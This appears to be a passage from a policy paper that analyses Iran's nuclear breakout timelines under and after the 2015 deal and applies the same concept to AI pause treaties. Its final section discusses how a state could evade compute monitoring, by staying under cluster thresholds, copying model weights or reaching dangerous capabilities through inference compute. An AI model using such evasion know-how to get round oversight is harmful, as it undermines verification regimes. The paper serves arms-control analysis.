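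The next table changes one input at a time. Like the base case, it uses the ideal formula, with no allowance for set-up or cascade losses.

| Change from the base case | Breakout time, months |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| 0.66 SWU per machine, Tehran's rating | 15.9 |
| 1.0 SWU per machine | 10.5 |
| 1.3 SWU per machine | 8.1 |
| No enriched stock | 14.1 |
| 600 kg of low-enriched UF6 | 9.1 |
| 1,235 kg, enough feed for a whole bomb | 3.9 |
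| Stored IR-1s return at 500 a month | 8.3 |
| Stored IR-1s return at 1,000 a month | 6.9 |

The annex caps enriched uranium but not natural uranium, so Iran could use more natural feed and leave 0.4 percent uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3 percent. That would cut the breakout time to 10.4 months.

### Which limit does the most

Before the deal, Iran's 9,000 working IR-1s, at 0.9 SWU per machine, and its ample stock gave it a breakout time of 2.2 months. On its own, reducing the machines to 5,060 would have raised this to only 3.9 months, while capping the stock at 300 kg on its own would have raised it to 6.5 months. Because breakout time is W divided by r, the effects of the two limits multiply. The stock cap triples W, and the machine limit cuts r by a little under half.

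The stock cap therefore lengthens breakout time more than the machine limit does, relative to the machines Iran was operating. If the baseline is instead all 18,000 or so installed IR-1s, the machine limit has a slightly larger effect, since it cuts the potential r by a factor of 3.6. The Center for American Progress's *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015) argues that the combination of restrictions matters more than any one of them.

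The stock cap became essential because the US accepted more centrifuges than it had first wanted. It initially proposed 1,500 IR-1s, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a US think tank that criticised the emerging deal. With that many machines, Iran would have needed about 13 months to make one bomb's worth of uranium, even from an ample stock of reactor-grade feed, assuming 0.7 percent tails. With the 5,060 machines the US accepted, a one-year breakout time depends on Iran continuing to give up uranium it has already enriched.

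FPRI considers a limit on stock weaker than a limit on machines, because Iran can exceed it without installing more centrifuges. It only has to stop shipping uranium out, perhaps blaming a breakdown or a transport delay. FPRI calls this a "creepout". The permitted centrifuges can produce about 120 kg of 3.67 percent UF6 a month, and each month of withheld output shortens the breakout time by a month, because a breakout would require that work anyway. In less than eight months, Iran would have enough feed for a whole bomb and be 3.9 months away from weapon-grade uranium. Inspectors would see the excess almost at once, but governments would face the political difficulty of deciding whether a late shipment was the start of a breakout.

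### The stored centrifuges

The deal did not require Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave roughly 14,000 of them in storage during a breakout. Richard Nephew, a former US sanctions official, agreed in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that Iran would use the machines, but argued that installing and balancing them takes a long time and that rushing the work breaks them. Iran had installed about 5,000 and then 6,000 centrifuges in its two fastest years. The table's installation rate of 500 a month matches the faster of those years, and it still shortens the breakout time by more than three months.

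Iran might beat its record if the machines and pipes were already made. According to FPRI, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not find a way to disable the cascades that would take more than six months to reverse. If all the surplus IR-1s returned to service after exactly six months, Iran would have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after 7.6 months.

The stored machines also included Iran's 1,000 or so IR-2ms. *Uranium*, a chapter of a Harvard Belfer Center guide to the deal, estimates that each would be three to five times as powerful as an IR-1. Running them from the first day would cut the breakout time to between 5.8 and 7.3 months, so they are more valuable to Iran than several thousand extra IR-1s.

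The ideal formula gives a breakout time of about seven or eight months using stored machines, rather than twelve. Real cascades would probably be slower. The Institute, which allows for losses, calculated a breakout time of one year even with 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, compared with 8.4 months by the ideal formula. *Uranium* also bases its estimate of roughly a year on the observed output of the IR-1 and on cascades that Iran had not arranged for making highly enriched uranium.

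Nephew also argues that storing the spare centrifuges made violations easier to detect. If Iran had destroyed its spares, it would have demanded a factory to replace broken machines, and legitimate production would have made secret production harder to spot. But reinstalling 13,000 centrifuges while inspectors were watching would be "hard to miss".

### What the year had to pay for

Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told the Senate that the deal provided "sufficient lead time to respond" if Iran's programme turned out not to be peaceful. According to Heinonen and Henderson, Washington reasoned that a year would leave time to detect a violation and then take diplomatic or military action.

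After a first indication of cheating, governments would have to confirm the evidence. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, an article reprinted by Derasat, former CIA director Michael Hayden, Olli Heinonen and Iran scholar Ray Takeyh warn that this would require a bureaucratic process. Diplomacy and sanctions would follow, and force would come last.

Sanctions take the most time. Robert Menendez, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Kerry in 2014 that every round of sanctions had taken at least six months to become enforceable, and longer to enforce. Bombing the enrichment plants would be much faster, and FPRI estimates that the United States or Israel could do it within a few weeks.

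A breakout time of about a year makes sanctions an option. Heinonen's three months to detect concealed work, up to two weeks for the IAEA's board to act and six months for sanctions to become enforceable add up to roughly nine and a half months. That leaves about two months of an 11.6-month breakout time for economic pressure to work or for a military strike. With a six-month breakout time, Iran would have enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb before new sanctions became enforceable. With two or three months, force would be the only response left.

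Kerry's 2014 testimony weakens that case. He said that if Iran openly broke out, "sanctions are not going to be what make the difference", and the United States would probably respond immediately. On that view, a few months of breakout time would be enough. In July 2015, according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal*, he instead described a response that would start with renewed sanctions and then move to stronger measures, up to "the most draconian options".

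The deal made the sanctions step faster than Menendez had assumed. Senator Bob Corker acknowledged at the July hearing that the deal's "snapback" provision let the United States restore the earlier international sanctions on its own. But he objected that Iran could respond by leaving the deal and restarting its programme, and that Iran's leverage would grow once it had recovered its money and trade.

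### How quickly inspectors would notice

Ordinary IAEA inspections follow timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon the agency should detect that a state has diverted one significant quantity. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. The goals are longer for material that needs more work before it can go into a bomb. The agency estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into weapon-grade metal takes 3 to 12 months, according to Lincy and Milhollin.

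A one-year goal would have been useless against a country two or three months from enough material for a bomb. The quantities were also poorly suited to Iran. At 3.67 percent enrichment, a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is about 3,000 kg of UF6, ten times Iran's entire permitted stock.

The JCPOA therefore added much closer monitoring at the declared plants. Under the annex, Iran had to allow instruments that measure enrichment while the plant is running and electronic seals that report their status to inspectors on site. Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily, and the number cleared to work in Iran was to rise to between 130 and 150. If Iran began enriching above 3.67 percent at Natanz, inspectors would probably know within days, leaving more than eleven months for everything that had to follow detection.

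Much of the argument in 2015 concerned a slower procedure for places that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected forbidden activity at such a place, it would explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access. The annex then gave Iran and the agency 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had another 7 days to decide by consensus or by five votes, so the United States, its three European partners and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had 3 days to comply.

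The resulting 24 days would use up about 7 percent of an 11.6-month breakout time. But the 24 days start with the request for access, and the annex sets no deadline for the exchange of questions and answers that comes before the request.

Moniz defended the 24-day procedure as an addition to the IAEA's existing right to request access with 24 hours' notice. The old rules set no time limit on disputes. In 2003 Iran delayed access to a site in Tehran for six months and tried to clean it up, yet samples still revealed nuclear activity. This is good evidence that traces of uranium outlast a 24-day delay, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could detect work that leaves no such traces, such as tests of conventional explosives.

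### Was a year the right target?

When a reporter asked in March 2015 why the target was one year and not nine or fifteen months, a US official first replied that the decision was so old they would have to look it up. The official then cited a secret model and "very complicated calculations", according to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), an opinion piece hostile to the talks. This did not answer the question, because a model of enrichment can estimate whether a set of limits yields twelve months, but not whether twelve months is enough.

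Gary Samore, who had been President Obama's coordinator for arms control, said in remarks quoted by FPRI that the administration needed a one-year figure "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". A figure chosen partly for its appeal can still be reasonable, and based on the rough budget above, a year was probably about the shortest time in which sanctions could play a part. But that budget is too rough to justify treating one year as a strict cutoff between failure and success.

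Governments might also waste the time. In an extract published by Mosaic as *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014), the Israeli arms control researcher Emily Landau argued that detection, decision and action would run into disputed evidence and political constraints "at every turn". PJ Media gives the example of North Korea, which was still building weapons almost nine years after the UN first imposed sanctions over its nuclear tests. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* adds that the benchmark only makes sense with a credible threat of force at the end. FPRI suggests that a short breakout time might deter Iran better, because Iran would expect bombing rather than months of bargaining.

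Later events give this worry some support. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Iran notified the IAEA of each step in advance, according to the Arms Control Association, so detection took almost no time. A year later Iran was still exceeding the limits. The case was unusual because the United States had left first and Iran was offering to return to compliance in exchange for sanctions relief, but it still shows that fast detection does not by itself produce a response.

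### The dispute over expiry

Stephen Rademaker accepted the one-year estimate in *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, and asked why a year would be so important in 2015 but not 10 to 15 years later. The limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges was to end after year 10, while the caps on enriched uranium stock and enrichment level would last until year 15. From the end of year 8, Iran could make parts for up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, and after year 10 it could make complete machines. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

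The formula shows roughly how breakout time would decline. According to *Uranium*, Iran reportedly planned to replace its IR-1s with a few thousand IR-2ms or IR-4s by the end of year 13. Three thousand machines, each three to five times as productive as an IR-1, would cut the breakout time to between 3.9 and 6.5 months, even with the stock still capped at 300 kg. By then Iran could also have about 1,000 IR-6s and 1,000 IR-8s. If an IR-6 produces 5 SWU a year and an IR-8 produces seven to sixteen times as much as an IR-1 (FPRI's range), adding them would cut the time to between 1.6 and 2.7 months. Once the stock cap expired, an ample supply of reactor-grade uranium would reduce it to two to four weeks. These centrifuge outputs were projections that Iran might not have achieved. The estimates in *Uranium* for year 15 varied over much the same range, from a few weeks to two or three months.

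Obama told NPR that after 13 to 15 years breakout times might have "shrunk almost down to zero", according to Endtime's *State Dep't Clarifies Obama's 'Muddled' Words on Iran Nuclear Breakout Time*. State Department spokeswoman Marie Harf then said he had meant a future without a deal, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Obama Didn't Actually Mean Iran Could Quickly Build Bomb in 13 Years*. Obama's original statement fits the published limits better than Harf's correction does.

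Supporters of the deal had three replies. One was that it did not really expire, because some provisions last 25 years or longer, according to a statement reprinted by The Iran Primer. Under the annex, Iran accepts monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of key centrifuge parts for 20, and the ban on certain weapons-related work has no end date. These provisions help with detection latency but don't lengthen the breakout time. If the breakout time falls to a few weeks, even immediate detection leaves no time for sanctions.

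Another reply was that Iran would use the decade to earn trust. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations*, an official described the later years as a "soft landing". The limits did not depend on this hope about Iranian politics coming true.

The strongest reply was Kerry's warning to Congress that without an agreement, "year 15 or 16 or 20 starts tomorrow". Iran's breakout time was already two or three months, so even under the pessimistic estimates for year 15, the deal meant a decade of greater safety before the danger returned to roughly its existing level, or somewhat worse. Rademaker's objection shows that the deal postponed the problem, but not that rejecting the deal would have solved it.

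### Why count one bomb?

Critics and supporters of the deal agreed that a state would be unlikely to break out for a single weapon. Kerry told Congress that no nation would consider itself nuclear capable with one bomb. Nephew called a single crude device the most precarious position for a new nuclear state, because it invites attack without a reliable way to retaliate. FPRI added that Iran would need to test a design, which would use up its first bomb, and that even three bombs' worth of material might not be enough if tests failed.

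The deal looks better when measured by the time Iran would need to make several bombs' worth of uranium. The first bomb's worth would use up the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium, so Iran would have to make the second entirely from natural uranium, which would take another 14 months. In total, two would take almost 26 months and three about 40. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs, and 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges could have produced three bombs' worth in six and a half months.

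But governments could not safely wait for the second or third. Inspectors know where the uranium is while it is in a declared plant. Once Iran had 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium, it could move the material to an unknown location, and bombing the plant would no longer remove it.

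## What one-bomb estimates leave out

A one-bomb estimate measures how long a declared plant would take to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It leaves out the time needed to build the weapon and the possibility of a secret plant. It also depends on outsiders knowing how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges the state has. Outsiders lost most of that knowledge about Iran when the bombing of its nuclear sites began in June 2025.

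### Building the weapon

Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon range from two weeks to two years. According to the Arms Control Association, a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build a bomb. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US and Israeli intelligence estimates from just before the 2025 strikes. US analysts expected Iran to need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. These two estimates differ partly because the US figure included time for testing and a delivery system.

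Mossad's figure of 15 days is hard to reconcile with what inspectors had found, even for a crude device. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports indicate that Iran has neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system, and Iran may also lack experience in making uranium metal. That figure is plausible only if Iran had done most of this work in secret.

In *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, Albright (2024) estimates that Iran could build a crude device in six months. He says it might still need to run a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete device with a substitute metal in its core, and to do more work on the neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction at the right moment. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) estimate that missile warheads would take longer, a year or two.

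A long assembly time does not guarantee a long warning. Under the 2015 limits, enrichment would have taken about a year, so Iran would have had to start immediately, in plants that inspectors visited. By 2024 it would have taken about a week, so Iran could have left it until the rest of the weapon was nearly ready. Albright describes a six-month programme in which Iran works on the other parts in small hidden facilities and diverts its enriched uranium only in the fourth month. Western intelligence might miss the early work. Inspectors would probably notice the diversion, but Iran could hold them off for a few weeks by claiming a fire or an accident. T would be six months and D about four months or more, leaving less than two months for R.

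Critics and supporters of the 2015 deal both thought Iran was unlikely to risk an attack for one bomb, partly because a test would use up the bomb. A test can also fail, and FPRI notes that North Korea had two failures in a row. In April 2020 the Wisconsin Project judged a dash to a single bomb impractical, because other states would probably detect it and retaliate before Iran succeeded.

This argument was stronger when enriching uranium for more bombs took much longer. Under the deal's limits, three bombs' worth would have taken about 40 months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimated that by then Iran could make enough for nine in one month. According to Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran*, Iran also had enough 60 percent enriched uranium for at least one gun-type bomb, which would not need testing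 but would be larger and heavier than an implosion weapon. The threat of attack probably deters less now, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 even though US intelligence had publicly concluded that year that Iran was not building a weapon.

### Enriching uranium in secret

Outsiders cannot calculate the breakout time of an undeclared plant because they do not know its rate r. Hidden clusters would pose the same problem under an AI agreement. Analysts can only estimate what a plant of a given size could do. In 2020 Albright and Burkhard did this for 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, about as many machines as Fordow was built to hold. Rating each machine at about 3.6 SWU a year, they estimated that the plant could make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 3.1 months, with a range of 2.7 to 3.9 months. They had some basis for choosing 3,000, since Iran had prepared space at Natanz for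 about that many IR-2ms before the deal. It had installed only 1,008, and the IAEA had not established how many of the others it had made.

The estimate assumes that the secret plant starts with low-enriched uranium made elsewhere. It would need 900 to 1,250 kg of UF6, depending on the enrichment level. Iran's declared stock of suitable material was about that size in February 2020, so Iran would have had to move most or all of it to the plant. Inspectors still had good access to the declared plants and would soon have found about a tonne of UF6 missing. Even if the secret plant had stayed secret, other governments would have known about the breakout and had most of the 3.1 months to look for the plant.

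To keep the whole effort hidden, Iran would also have to make the feed in secret. By the ideal formula, producing 1,250 kg of 3.5 percent UF6 from natural uranium takes about 3,700 SWU. This would occupy the same 3,000 machines for another four months, bringing the total to about seven months. Iran would also need nearly ten tonnes of natural UF6, which it would have to divert or make in a hidden conversion plant. The deal's 300 kg cap on enriched uranium therefore slowed the secret route as well, since it allowed only about a quarter of the feed required.

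With feed already enriched to 60 percent, both the plant and the diversion can be far smaller. Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website on Iran, calculates that one weapon would take 33.4 kg of this uranium and about 112 SWU. A cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges could do this in about five weeks, at Iran Watch's rating of 6.6 SWU a year per machine. The cascade would fit into less than 200 square metres, compared with about 3,000 for a plant the size of Fordow.

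All of this concerns what Iran could do. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment.

### From twelve months to zero

When the United States left the deal in May 2018, Iran's breakout time was about 12 months. By February 2020 the estimate had dropped to about four months, after Iran exceeded the deal's caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level. Iran then began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, and brought more advanced centrifuges into use, which cut the time from months to days. In early 2023 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress that it had fallen to "about 12 days", according to International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*.

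| Date | Time to one bomb's worth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 months | Kahl, in International Business Times |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official, in Congressional Research Service |
| June 2022 | Zero | Albright and Burkhard |
| Early 2023 | About 12 days | Kahl, in International Business Times |
| August 2024 | About one week | Institute for Science and International Security |
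| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency, in Congressional Research Service |

The zero in June 2022 comes from a change of definition. Iran then had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains 25.9 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Albright and Burkhard counted this as enough for a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. The officials were still estimating the time to reach 90 percent, which Albright and Burkhard put at a few weeks. Both approaches are defensible, but the zero and the earlier 3.8 months measure the time to different forbidden results.

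Once breakout time had fallen to about a week, it also stopped being a good measure of Iran's progress. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew about tenfold between June 2022 and June 2025, while the one-bomb estimate hardly changed. A better measure was how many bombs Iran could enrich enough uranium for in a month. Albright and his institute estimated two in June 2022, six in January 2024 and nine that August.

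By 2025, Iran could on paper have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in about 18 hours. The Wisconsin Project estimated that Iran's production centrifuges could do about 130 SWU a day and that one bomb's worth from the 60 percent stock required 96 SWU. A realistic breakout time would therefore have consisted mostly of P, the time to prepare the cascades.

The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, so its inspectors might not notice a faster breakout in time. Iran had also been cutting back their access for years. In February 2021 it stopped sharing data from its centrifuge workshops, and in June 2022 it made the IAEA remove its monitoring equipment from them. The agency put back a few cameras in 2023 but could not see the recordings. By mid-2025 inspectors had also lost their daily access to Natanz and Fordow.

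### The strikes and the missing stock

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in about a week later. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. It could not identify a way for Iran's centrifuge plants to make weapon-grade uranium. For the first time in over 15 years, its analysis of the IAEA's reports did not include a breakout estimate.

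The uranium probably survived the bombing. The IAEA's last estimate was that Iran had a stockpile of 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent on the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency considers this enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. The Congressional Research Service describes the 440.9 kg as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), but that mass of UF6 would contain only enough uranium for about seven bombs. The ten-bomb figure is consistent only with 440.9 kg of uranium.

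Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute that 265 to 287 kg may lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest believed to be at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so anyone who could get into the tunnels could move it without large vehicles. US intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that the material was under rubble and that Iran had "no plan" to recover it.

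By then a second war had started, with Israel and the United States attacking Tehran and other cities on 28 February 2026. Fighting continued until a ceasefire in April. In June Washington and Tehran agreed to negotiate a nuclear settlement within 60 days but missed the August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

The IAEA has not been able to inspect any of the bombed sites since June 2025. A year later, it reported that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, or on whether Iran had stopped enriching (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). In November 2026, it again reported that it could not verify the stock (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).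 The only site inspectors had visited was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

The agency has also lost track of an enrichment plant. Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

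The diplomatic response has been slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on the day Iran declared the Isfahan plant, but did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until September 2026 (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In his estimate before the deal, Heinonen had allowed a week or two for formal action by the board. Two wars and several rounds of talks explain some of the 15-month delay, but a real breakout could also happen during a crisis. Murphy adds that the Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure.

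Iran's position had not softened by early December 2026. Mohammad Eslami, head of its atomic energy organisation, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that access to the damaged sites was not under consideration. He added that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had not authorised nuclear talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). Araghchi said the same week that Iran would negotiate if it saw sincere intent from Washington. Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, arguing that no binding treaty sets one, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026).

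None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, a November 2026 article by Stephen N R, reports no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to build one. US intelligence told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

### What a breakout figure can still mean

Without a count of the uranium or the working centrifuges, outsiders cannot estimate W or r, so no single breakout time is well founded. They can still calculate breakout times under particular assumptions, as Iran Watch did for secret plants of three sizes, each with a mix of advanced centrifuges. The table gives the minimum time to make 100 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which Iran Watch counts as enough for five weapons.

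| Centrifuges | From 60% uranium | From 5% uranium | From natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 | 15 days | 153 days | 496 days |
| 1,566 | 29 days | 305 days | 992 days |
| 1,044 | 45 days | 473 days | 1,535 days |

These times exclude building the plant and installing the machines. Of the two unknowns in the table, the enrichment level of the starting uranium matters more than the number of centrifuges. Tripling the number of centrifuges cuts the time by two-thirds, but starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent instead of natural uranium cuts it by 97 percent. Iran would not need to recover all of its 60 percent stock, since half would be enough for six weapons by Iran Watch's count.

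Even so, a small error in the centrifuge count could matter. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10 percent more advanced centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025 than it installed at its declared plants, it would have more than 1,300 spare machines. By Iran Watch's capacity ratings, these could do about 6,100 SWU a year, enough to make one bomb's worth from 60 percent enriched uranium in a week. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, estimates that Iran kept at least several hundred centrifuges.

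CSIS adds preparation time to its scenarios. If Iran can reach its whole uranium stock and has enough hidden centrifuges, it might need six weeks to install nine IR-6 cascades and then 5 to 10 days to enrich enough for one weapon. CSIS widens this to a breakout time of one to three months. If Iran can't reach its 20 and 60 percent enriched uranium, CSIS gives at least 6 to 12 months. That looks too short, because under CSIS's own assumptions, making the centrifuges, installing them and enriching the uranium would take about 9 to 17 months if Iran did them one after another.

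US intelligence agencies estimate the time to a finished bomb instead. Before June 2025 they put it at three to six months, and afterwards at nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which relies on anonymous sources. The estimate had not changed after two months of the 2026 war, in which US forces mostly attacked conventional targets. It did not shrink over time either, because it is measured from when Iran decides to build a bomb, not from the end of the last strike.

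Other assessments disagreed less than they seemed to. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that commentators were confusing the time needed to rebuild the whole programme with the time needed to build one weapon. The arms control experts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis thought that Iran could still use its surviving uranium and centrifuges to build a weapon within a year. That is compatible with the estimate in INSS's *Between A Nuclear Agreement and Active Containment* that Iran would need one to two years to regain the ability to reach 90 percent enrichment within two weeks of deciding to do so. However, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said that the strikes had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons by "many years", which contradicts Acton and Lewis unless the surviving uranium is unusable or out of reach.

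The time it would take to detect a breakout is now as uncertain as breakout time itself. Governments must rely on satellites and spies, and they keep the Isfahan site under continuous surveillance. If Iran dug out the cylinders there, other states might notice before any enrichment began, which would give them more warning than the one-week breakout time of early 2025 did. But Iran may have moved some of the uranium before the strikes. On the first day of the strikes, Araghchi told the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean that Iran had moved it. Watching the tunnels at Isfahan would not reveal a breakout that used uranium stored elsewhere.

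If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the 440.9 kg. They have no such baseline for centrifuges, because for more than four years before the bombing they could not monitor centrifuge production.

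## What would count as an AI breakout

Even when analysts no longer knew how much uranium or how many centrifuges Iran had, they could still define breakout as producing enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. An AI breakout has no agreed endpoint. It could be a training run above a fixed number of FLOP, a model with a specified dangerous capability, or a secret programme that overtakes a rival's paused one. Only the FLOP limit gives a definite value for the remaining work W, but the size of a training run is an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is.

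### A training run above a fixed size

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the ban on further training starts at 10^23 FLOP.

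These limits come with a limit on unmonitored hardware, which would require owners to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but could not practically reach the ban threshold of 10^24.

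Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit FLOP because a developer can estimate it before training, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities that early. The ban starts slightly below the size of runs near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected smaller models not to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and wanted a buffer against better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the existing maximum.

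One objection to this definition is that nobody can scrap the existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and Grok 4 had taken about 500 times that amount. Developers have published the weights of many of these models. A state that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have broken out by this definition, but might have gained little beyond what it could already download. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using the published models, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them.

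The limit makes more sense as a tripwire than as a measure of danger. The draft treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Other states could therefore respond without first proving what the finished model could do.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a set size. The limits range from 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10^27 in two others. A limit of 10^27 is above the estimate for Grok 4, so it largely avoids the objection about existing models, but it permits any run up to that size. On the same cluster, a run at the higher limit would take a thousand times as long as one at the lower limit. The disagreement over whether to count 20 or 28 kg of uranium per bomb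 involves a factor of only 1.4.

### A named dangerous capability

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) instead bases its definition on danger. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another model that could. The definition also covers models that someone could modify to do either. This threshold is close to what other states would want to prevent, but nobody knows how much training it takes to reach it, so nobody can calculate W.

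Tests of a finished model come too late to warn of a breakout, and they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore rejects them as the main trigger for a pause, but recommends using them to set the FLOP limit. That seems sensible, since regulators can test permitted models regularly and lower the limit if small ones are unexpectedly capable.

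A model's abilities also depend on how its operator runs it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can perform at frontier level if the operator spends more computation on each task, for example by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer. An operator might therefore reach a dangerous capability without further training. Barnett replies that this may take so much computation that it would require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

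Once a dangerous model exists, other states may have no way to undo the breakout. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it. Iran could have hidden a bomb's worth of uranium but not duplicated it, whereas model weights can be copied. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that even if the owner deleted every copy, other states might never be able to verify it.

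### Overtaking a paused rival

In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a breakout is complete when the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped. This threshold reflects the fear that a rival will secretly pull ahead, which makes governments reluctant to pause. The follower takes twelve months to close a six-month gap because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to copy as the gap closes.

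This threshold doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. If both countries paused at a harmless level, one could overtake the other without endangering anyone. The threshold also can't be applied when the countries are equally advanced, because there is no gap to close. In that case, Gan counts a breakout as decisive only if it opens a long enough lead, and governments would have to judge how long is enough.

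The time to overtake depends heavily on how many chips the secret programme has. Gan's follower develops at full speed, but a secret programme would have far fewer chips under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-Chinese pause. The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

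### The head start from existing models

W also depends on the starting point. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade. If the operator starts from existing model weights, the share of the work already done depends on what it does with them.

An operator who continues training an existing model usually gets only a small head start. Abilities rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. Most of the work therefore comes at the end, unlike in uranium enrichment, where most of it comes early. Starting from a model trained with a tenth of the target FLOP saves at most a tenth of the work. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, starting from DeepSeek-V3 would save 0.3 percent, and starting from Grok 4 would save half.

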